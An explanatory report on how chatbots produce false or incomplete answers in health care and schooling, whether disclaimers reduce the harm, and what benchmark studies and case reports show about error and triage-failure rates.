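# Wrong chatbot answers in health care and education, and whether disclaimers reduce the harm

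## What are hallucinations and disclaimers, and who meets them?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. People ask them about many things, including symptoms, medicines, homework and exam topics. The answers are often right, but some contain a *hallucination*, which is a plausible statement that is false or that the relevant source or evidence does not support. The usual safeguard is a *disclaimer*, a short notice beside the answers saying that they may be wrong or do not replace professional advice.

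### How a false answer comes out fluent

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone types a question, the program passes the conversation so far to the model, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a three-hundred-word answer.

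The probabilities come from training. In the main stage, the developer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of books, web pages and other writing. Further training makes an answer more likely if human raters or automatic graders scored similar ones highly. What the model has learned about a drug or a battle is stored in the same numbers that produce its grammar, not in a separate table of facts. It tends to be right where the training text was plentiful and consistent. For a rarely prescribed drug or an obscure journal article, a wrong continuation may have a substantial probability. Suppose the model gives 60% to the correct dose and 25% to a dose twice as high. If the program draws in proportion to those numbers, about one conversation in four will contain the double dose, in an otherwise identical sentence.

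The style of a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct, because the model produces wrong sentences by the same procedure as right ones. Both can have the same "fluency, confidence, and rhetorical coherence", according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews how people deal with such errors. Readers may therefore lack cues such as an unsure student's hesitation or the look of a crank's website. Many products now have the model look up passages in a chosen collection and answer from them (retrieval), or work through a problem at length before answering. Both methods can reduce errors, but the model still writes the final text token by token and can misstate a passage it has just looked up.

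### Four failures under one name

People use "hallucination" loosely, for at least four things that can go wrong.

The plainest is the invented fact. A model asked for evidence may produce an article title, a journal and a year that look right and belong to nothing. Such references now turn up in the scientific record: Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* cites a letter in *The Lancet* whose authors identified more than 4,000 fabricated references across nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. (Not every one need have come from a chatbot; people forged references before.)

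Sometimes the user's question contains the falsehood. Someone asks which antibiotic works best against flu, and the chatbot recommends one, although antibiotics do not act on viruses. A pupil asks why Napoleon went into exile after winning at Waterloo, and the chatbot gives an explanation, although he lost that battle. The model predicts its answer from text that includes the question, so a false premise in the question makes answers that fit it more probable.

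A harmful omission is an answer that leaves out important information, though everything it says may be true. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a test in which a hypothetical patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure. The chatbot did not direct the patient to the emergency department. This is a failure of *triage*, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where to get it.

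Finally, a user can misapply a correct answer. A student who gets the right formula for simple interest but uses it on an account that pays compound interest will get the wrong result. Health cases can be less clear-cut. Riddle recounts one from a study in which two people described the same life-threatening scenario to a chatbot. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other left that phrase out, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying home. That advice suited the headache the second person described, but not the one in the scenario.

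Only the invented fact and the echoed premise are hallucinations in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a warning that an answer "may contain errors" prompts readers to look for false statements. They can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but checking each sentence of an incomplete answer would turn up nothing wrong, and the patient would still stay at home instead of seeking care.

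Blanchard and colleagues also define hallucination a little more broadly than plain falsehood, to include output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy or decision context. If a hospital's chatbot gives visiting hours that are correct for most hospitals but not for that one, the answer is still a hallucination.

### Who asks, and which tools answer

Many people ask general-purpose chatbots about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and that they come from over 40 million people a day. In January 2026 OpenAI counted over 230 million people a week asking about health or wellness, and by July *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include questions about everything from lab results to exercise routines.

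Surveys find that roughly a quarter to a third of American adults use AI for health information, depending on when and how they were asked. Gallup found in late 2025 that 25% had used AI for health information or advice. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, put use within the past year at 32% in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The highest figure, 34%, comes from Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey that counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. In that survey, a quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

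Many people use AI for health alongside ordinary care. Gallup found that, among people who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 59% had done research with it before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. Others have less access to care. In KFF's spring poll, just under a fifth of those who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and about as many said the same of not having a regular provider.

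Dedicated health chatbots are the second type of product. OpenAI opened a separate health space inside ChatGPT to a limited group early in 2026 and extended the service to American users in July. Users can connect medical records and data from Apple's health app for the model to use in its answers. During the trial, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the health space. For example, someone might ask about a food allergy while planning dinner. Safeguards placed only in the health space would therefore miss most health conversations. OpenAI now lets users bring their connected data into any conversation.

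In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure is 81% because it also counts doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

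OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with references, is the dominant chatbot for clinicians looking up information. About 65% of American doctors used it in April 2026, according to an NBC News report relayed by Gizmodo in *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which a French-language medical blog summarises in *OpenEvidence* (2026), covers 271 million questions from more than 950,000 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the questions were about treatment and only 14% about diagnosis, although most published tests of such tools concern diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, so doctors too often ask about subjects where they are least able to spot a wrong answer. The study did not measure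 accuracy, and three of its authors work for the company.

The best figures on chatbot use in education are for teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way, 21% some of it and 23% a little. The most common uses, each reported by about four in ten or more, were researching a topic and solving maths problems. In both, a wrong answer goes straight into what the pupil believes or hands in. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that an earlier Pew survey found 26% in 2024. That survey asked only about ChatGPT, so the real rise is probably somewhat smaller than 28 percentage points.

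Schools also choose tools themselves. A school-approved tutor, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, typically runs on the same kind of model as a general chatbot but is instructed to give hints and ask questions instead of giving the solution. Tools for teachers, such as MagicSchool, draft lesson plans, quizzes and feedback. A teacher, who may know the subject, reads these drafts first, but an error the teacher misses reaches a whole class. Pew asked teenagers about chatbots in general, so its figures do not show how much schoolwork students do with tutors chosen by their schools.

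### Labels and disclaimers

Two easily confused kinds of notice appear beside AI answers. An *AI label* marks a text as produced by AI, whether or not the text is correct. A *disclaimer* is about how reliable the answer is or how it should be used. The distinction matters legally because the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act are about telling people that they are dealing with AI.

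The wordings below are typical. The second is a warning that researchers have tested on medical students, and the third and fourth come from OpenAI's July announcement.

| Wording | AI label? | Disclaimer? | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Yes | No | Not stated |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | No | Yes, about errors | Not stated |
| "does not replace the care and judgment of qualified medical professionals" | No | Yes, about the tool's role | Implied: see a professional |
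| "verify important information" | No | Only by implication | Check, after deciding what is important |
| "AI-generated, for reference only" | Yes | Yes, about use | Implied: do not act on the answer alone |

"AI-generated, for reference only" therefore combines a label with a disclaimer. "AI-generated" is the label, identifying the answer's origin. The disclaimer, "for reference only", is a phrase from catalogues and price lists, and readers must infer from it that the answer might be false and that they should rely on another source. A patient who consults a chatbot as a reference could reasonably take the phrase as permission to do so.

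All five are the same for every answer. A disclaimer of this sort is a *general disclaimer*, and there is a simple limit to what it can convey. If the notice appears with certainty whether an answer is right or wrong, then

P(wrong | notice) = P(wrong).

Readers who thought a chatbot was infallible can learn from a general disclaimer that it makes mistakes, but no reader can learn from it which answer to doubt. That takes a signal that varies with the answer, such as stated doubt, highlighted words or a link to a source. This report calls such signals *answer-specific cues*.

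### Trust, checking and reliance

*Trust* is the degree to which someone believes that a chatbot's answers are right. *Reliance* is letting those answers change what they decide or do. The two can easily differ, because people will use a convenient chatbot even if they don't think highly of its answers. In a Pew poll that Healthcare Dive reported in spring 2026, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient.

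After forming an attitude to an answer and before acting on it, a person may go through *verification*, which is checking the answer against another source. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempting a check from finding the error, because a person can do the first without the second. They also point out that someone may realise an answer needs checking and go along with it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong. There is little survey evidence on checking. KFF found that 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, rising to 69% among those who use AI for health at least monthly, but this doesn't show whether they can. Fierce Healthcare cites another KFF result, that about 42% of people who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a health professional, though some of them will have checked elsewhere and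 some questions don't need a doctor.

People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, as when the chatbot approves the ibuprofen and the patient takes it. If the chatbot correctly advises against ibuprofen but the patient takes it anyway, because the advice came from a machine, the patient shows *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice that would have helped. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Checking the chatbot's answer against the leaflet in the packet would be *verification*.

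A student might ask a chatbot for the derivative of x² sin x and get 2x cos x, when the correct answer is 2x sin x + x² cos x. A student who copies the wrong answer into the homework is over-relying on the chatbot, while one who rejects the correct formula because it looks too complicated is under-relying on it. A careful student might check the wrong formula at x = 0 and miss the error, because the formula and the true slope are both zero there. At x = π/2 the formula still gives zero, but the true slope is π.

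## Why does a false answer do more harm in medicine and teaching?

A false answer does harm only if someone misses the error, acts on it and loses something as a result. Multiplying the chances of these steps by the size of the loss gives the expected harm:

expected harm = P(wrong) × P(missed) × P(acted on) × loss

P(missed) is the chance that the user overlooks the error if the answer contains one. P(acted on) is the chance that a user who has overlooked the error follows the answer. The loss is larger if nobody can undo the damage. Reliability engineers have long ranked faults in much the same way, by multiplying scores for how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each fault is. The formula leaves out people who notice an error and follow the answer anyway, as well as the harm from under-reliance.

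### One false sentence in three settings

Many people with rheumatoid arthritis take a drug called methotrexate once a week. Taking the weekly dose every day can shut down the bone marrow and kill them. Suppose a chatbot mistakenly gives the schedule as once a day in 5% of its answers, no matter who asks. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Setting | P(wrong) | P(missed) | P(acted on) | Loss (points) | Expected harm |
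|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a scene in which a character takes her tablets | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A patient asks how often to take the tablets | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 15 |
| A pharmacology student asks for revision notes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Thirty students get the same notes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 30 × 1,000 | 27 |

The novelist acts on the error by printing it, and the loss is an irritated letter from a pharmacist. The patient is more likely to catch the error, because the label on the box gives the weekly dose, but the expected harm is still about 370 times the novelist's. Even if the patient missed only one error in ten, it would be about 60 times the novelist's. The 2% for the student is the chance that the mistake goes uncorrected through exams, work with colleagues and a pharmacist's checks, and reaches a patient years later.

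Most tests of chatbots count errors, which shows only how often answers are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Doshi (2026) argues that tests of medical answers should also consider what would happen if someone followed them. Doshi's score adds up phrases that could lead to harm, such as instructions to stop a drug, and gives more weight to the more harmful ones. For example, discouraging someone from seeking care scores higher than a general remark about urgency. The score does not measure whether the advice is right, and even a correct instruction to go to the emergency room raises it, so it can only supplement a count of errors.

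Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must weigh similar factors before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk category. They include how widely people use the system, how many it could hurt, whether those people are at a disadvantage in knowledge, authority or age, and whether the outcome is easily reversible, which damage to health never is under the Act.

### Patients: large losses and little time

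In medicine, the size of the harm matters most. Some of it grows until the error is corrected, and some may remain afterward. A novelist can fix a factual error in the next printing, but a patient who has mistakenly taken methotrexate daily for two weeks may not recover after stopping.

Sometimes a delay of a few hours in treatment affects how much lasting damage a patient has. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who had double vision after a heart procedure. His specialist called it a harmless after-effect and told him to see a doctor or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT whether the procedure could be followed by visual disturbances. ChatGPT answered that it could, that they usually went away on their own, and that he should tell his doctor. He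 stayed at home until a third episode about 24 hours later, when he called an ambulance. The diagnosis was a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can be a warning sign of a stroke. He recovered fully, but a stroke during the delay could have disabled him for life.

The published part of the chat supports a milder reading than the title, which blames ChatGPT. The answer was mostly true and advised contacting a doctor, but it didn't mention the possibility of a stroke. The man had already thought of a stroke and hoped the chatbot would offer a less serious explanation and save him the trip. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, the answer urged immediate care.

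Patients usually lack the knowledge to check what they read. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, with averages of 4.06 and 3.85. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen short chatbot exchanges about five health problems, with one wrong answer for each problem. For heartburn, 76.5% judged the wrong answer inaccurate. For chest pain, which can mean a heart attack, only 41.7% did. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that errors about chest pain are easier to detect, but participants caught the chest pain error less often than the heartburn error. This doesn't show that danger makes people less careful, because some of the errors were much cruder than others. The wrong answer on heartburn told the user to ignore it because it is "never dangerous",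 a claim many people would doubt on any subject. The researchers also decided themselves which answers were wrong, without a clinician's review.

A doctor who hears about a false answer in time can stop the patient from acting on it. The survey *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that disagreements between AI and doctor were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI. Most asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. But in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 respondents had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional.

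### Learners: no way to judge

A wrong answer in a lesson rarely injures anyone, except in subjects like pharmacology, so the argument for treating teaching as a special case rests mainly on P(missed). A student who could reliably recognise a false rule would not need the lesson. For example, the wrong derivative of x² sin x in the previous section, 2x cos x, comes from multiplying the derivatives of the two factors. A student who does not yet know the product rule has no reason to object to it.

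A student who knows that the derivative of x² is 2x can see that multiplying derivatives is wrong, because it gives 1 for x · x. But the student has to suspect an error before trying this check, and a fluent answer can remove that suspicion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because language models tend to get these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they did so 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could request its advice, which was always wrong. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The participants were answering trivia questions, not trying to learn, but a student who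 becomes similarly unwilling to say "I don't know" is less likely to check the textbook.

Later lessons build on the error. The quotient rule and integration by parts both depend on the product rule, so a student who learned the wrong version will fail at those too, and may blame calculus itself. A later lesson can also expose the error. A pharmacology student who believes that patients take methotrexate every day can discover the mistake on learning that many take folic acid on a different day from their methotrexate.

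The expected harm in the table's last row would also be 27 if thirty students used thirty separate chatbots, each with its own 5% chance of error. But with separate chatbots, one or two students on average get the wrong notes, and they can find the mistake by comparing notes with a neighbour. With one shared set of notes, there is a 95% chance that nobody is wrong and a 5% chance that the whole class is, in which case comparing notes seems to confirm the mistake. Sharing therefore does harm by raising P(missed). Textbooks also share errors, but thousands of teachers read the same page and can report a mistake to the publisher, while only the student reads a private conversation with a chatbot tutor.

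When a chatbot carries a hospital's or school's name, people may be more likely to miss a false answer and more likely to act on it. A pupil whose school assigns a chatbot tutor can reasonably assume that someone has tested it. Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing a tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise. They report that studies of chatbots offered in an organisation's name are rare, so the size of this effect is unknown.

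### The man who replaced his salt

The bromide case, probably the best-known case of harm after a chatbot's health answer, shows how hard it can be to establish even the first factor. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide is chemically similar to chloride and registers as chloride on the usual blood test, so his results seemed to show far too much chloride. Within a day of arriving he was seeing and hearing things that were not there, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily.

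As the patient improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was unhealthy and was surprised that the literature dealt only with cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment with removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

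His doctors never obtained the conversation. They write that he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Without the conversation, nobody can establish what he asked, whether the answer was about food or carried a warning, or whether he already had bromide in mind. He may have misapplied a correct answer about cleaning products, but if he asked about food, the answer was dangerously wrong. He might also have found bromide without a chatbot, since he distilled his own water and kept to an extremely restrictive diet.

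The doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, one of the two versions the man could have used. The answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable but doesn't show what he read. Retellings tend to leave out this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot suggested that he swap one salt for the other, and *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* says he followed advice on reducing salt.

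The advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide is older than any chatbot. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends the compound for epilepsy and adds that it can replace common salt in food, for instance with bread, butter or eggs. By the early twentieth century, bromide was in many over-the-counter remedies, and doctors thought it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. A model trained on old books could in principle reproduce such advice from a real source.

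The man had three months to check the advice, and one question to a pharmacist could have ended the experiment. The damage turned out to be reversible. Newer models may handle the question better. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put it to four chatbots in October 2026 and none repeated the bromide error, although their answers to this and other health questions had omissions. Such cases also don't show how often chatbots hurt people, and governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents, as Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare*.

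### Is the comparison fair?

Casual writing can also do harm. A chatbot drafting a funny retirement speech might falsely add that the colleague was once suspended for theft, and reading this out would damage the colleague's reputation in front of everyone they work with. False citations have caused trouble on a larger scale. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 court cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, and judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that do not exist. Those lawyers could have looked up each case in minutes, so P(missed) can be high even among people who are able to check.

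Many health and study questions, however, have low stakes. Someone who gets a wrong answer about whether to stretch before or after a run will probably come to no harm, and a pupil given the wrong date for Waterloo loses a mark. So the subject of a question is only a rough guide to the factors in the formula.

A more serious objection is that the table compares the chatbot with a source that is never wrong, when it should compare it with whatever the patient would have used instead. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a friend would get the methotrexate question wrong 20% of the time and that the patient would treat the friend's answer just like the chatbot's. The expected harm would then be 60 points, against 15 for the chatbot. A pharmacist might be wrong 0.2% of the time, and even if the patient nearly always followed the advice, the expected harm would be about 2 points. The chatbot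 therefore increases the expected harm for a patient who would have phoned the pharmacist and greatly reduces it for one who would have asked the friend.

The results of real comparisons depend just as much on what the chatbot is compared with. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 drug questions that health professionals had sent to a German university hospital's drug information service in 2023. Three doctors who did not know the source of each answer preferred the service's answers to ChatGPT's and found fewer factual errors in them. The study compared ChatGPT 3.5, which is long obsolete, with specialists whose answers a senior physician approves. Smaller clinics often can't afford such a service. A review of studies with other comparisons, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that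 people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than doctors' answers, and that the studies generally found some inaccuracies but no major harmful errors. For the public, the most relevant comparison is with their usual sources. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study of 1,298 people in which those using chatbots did no better at identifying conditions and choosing care than those using whatever they normally would. That study also tested older models.

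In teaching, the alternative to a chatbot may be a good teacher, a classmate who is also guessing, or leaving the exercise blank. A pupil with no one to ask at home can gain from a chatbot that is occasionally wrong, as long as the errors don't persist.

People might also be more careful when an answer matters, which would lower P(missed) where the loss is large. This is plausible but untested. Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed varied the category of content. Studies of medical answers used only medical answers, so they cannot show whether the same people would have checked a less important answer less carefully.

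Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and recorded which websites they visited. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer. Paying for accuracy made a modest difference in the film experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, participants asked for AI advice slightly less often, and the share of correct answers among those with access to it rose from 10% to 17%.

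*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with suggestions from an image-recognition program. Some were told that the disease was mild. Others were told that it was life-threatening, and they stood to lose a larger bonus for mistakes. The second group followed the program's wrong suggestions more often, even though they took longer over each picture. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgement may defer to the machine under pressure. That would also describe a frightened patient, but the experiment involved no chatbot and no real illness.

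## How often is health advice from chatbots wrong, and what do people do with it?

Researchers estimate P(wrong), the first factor in the formula above, by asking chatbots medical questions and grading the answers. Recent tests report failure rates from about 3% to just over 50%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure. Fewer studies have looked at what people do with the answers, and in most of them, people using a chatbot did worse than the chatbot did alone.

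### Severe errors and missing advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) that grades harm in unusual detail. They took messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist about a patient and changed any identifying details. Specialists approved ten cases in each of ten fields. Each of the 100 cases also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

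For every case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 actions. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, including 23 specialists, rated the actions from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each one. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. The potential harm is severe for ratings of 9 and 1, moderate for 8 and 2, and mild for 7 and 3. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A language model compares each answer with the list, and its judgments agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

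In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Its plan included monitoring and a stopping rule, and would look careful to a doctor who read only that answer.

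The latest version of the benchmark covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, tested mostly in May and June 2026. Depending on the model, answers contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Irrelevant changes to a case lowered every model's score.

Wu and colleagues also found that a doctor doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. This may be the more relevant comparison for a doctor who would otherwise wait months for a specialist's opinion.

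The share of omissions is probably somewhat overstated. The grader often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the missing items were about counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. General-purpose models scored better when the researchers asked them for complete advice. The researchers also calculated the rates as if a doctor would follow each answer exactly and add nothing, so the rates describe the advice and not what would happen to patients.

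### Questions that invite a wrong answer

In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They graded an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, BMJ Group's press release about the study in *BMJ Open*.

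The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a single correct answer. By topic, they did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

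The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats or disclaimers, and declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references.

Differences between the chatbots were small. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. BMJ Group describes Grok's 58% as *highly* problematic, but that would leave only about 21 such answers for the other four chatbots together. This is hard to reconcile with BMJ Group's statement that quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

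Tests of newer models with more ordinary questions have had less alarming results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports that 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but the graders judged none of them potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. Chatbots did worse on diet. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* covers 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan nutrition. The answers were broadly useful, but all five chatbots produced some potentially harmful content. A question about vegan food can also be a medical question, for example if the person asking is pregnant.

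Chatbots still invent references, even after several generations of models. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18% and 50% of the references ChatGPT-5.2 gave for questions about rosacea, a skin disease, did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less helpful but leaves fewer references that could be wrong.

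### Missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ran the test mentioned earlier in which the chatbot failed to send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to the emergency department. They wrote 30 scenarios for ChatGPT's health space, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added measurements such as blood results. By varying details such as the patient's race and sex, they obtained 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

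- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: get seen within a day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The chatbot chose a level of urgency below D, the correct level, in 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (52%). That figure became a headline, but it covers only two conditions, ketoacidosis and a worsening asthma attack, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed no emergencies in another 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels, 96% of the answers were acceptable. The chatbot told about two thirds of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

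Most of the misses were errors of judgement about facts the chatbot already had. In one asthma answer, it correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was inconsistent in showing its banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old wrote of having thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of 16 when the same message included normal blood results.

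Newer models missed fewer of these emergencies, but the number they missed depended on how the researchers let them answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 60 original cases. With the original wording, 81.8% of their answers were within the accepted range, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same cases. The researchers then reworded the cases as a patient might write them, keeping the medical facts the same, and let the models answer either with a letter or in prose. The table gives the share of answers below D for the four emergency cases.

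| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The prose answers were more cautious than the 50% suggests, although that figure appears to confirm the original 52%. When a patient described ketoacidosis without any blood results, the models wrote that it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then had to reduce this advice to a single letter, and they mostly chose C. A physician who reviewed a sample of such answers considered them safe and did not think the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

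Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline figure is largely a result of the format. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the advice is safe. "Go if your ketones are high" protects only a patient who can and does measure them. A patient without a meter has to notice the last part of the instruction.

Two other tests suggest that the best newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of its answers to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These percentages are rough because each chatbot gave only 50 answers to high-risk cases.

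*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high each time. They also rated their confidence as high for 95.6% of all answers with a rating, so a user could not have used these ratings to identify the dangerous answers.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Comparing these results does not show that chatbots are worse at triage than at advising specialists' patients, or that they improved by a particular amount between 2025 and 2026.

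| Test | Question | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A doctor's question to a specialist | At least one potentially severe error in the case | 2.9–24.6% of cases |
| *BMJ Open* audit, as reported by BMJ Group | A public health question worded to invite misinformation | Advice that could lead to harm or ineffective treatment | 50% of answers |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | An emergency, with four levels to choose from | Any level below "emergency department now" | 52% of answers |
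| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | A high-risk breathing problem | Less urgent care than the doctors' reference level | 8–22% of answers |

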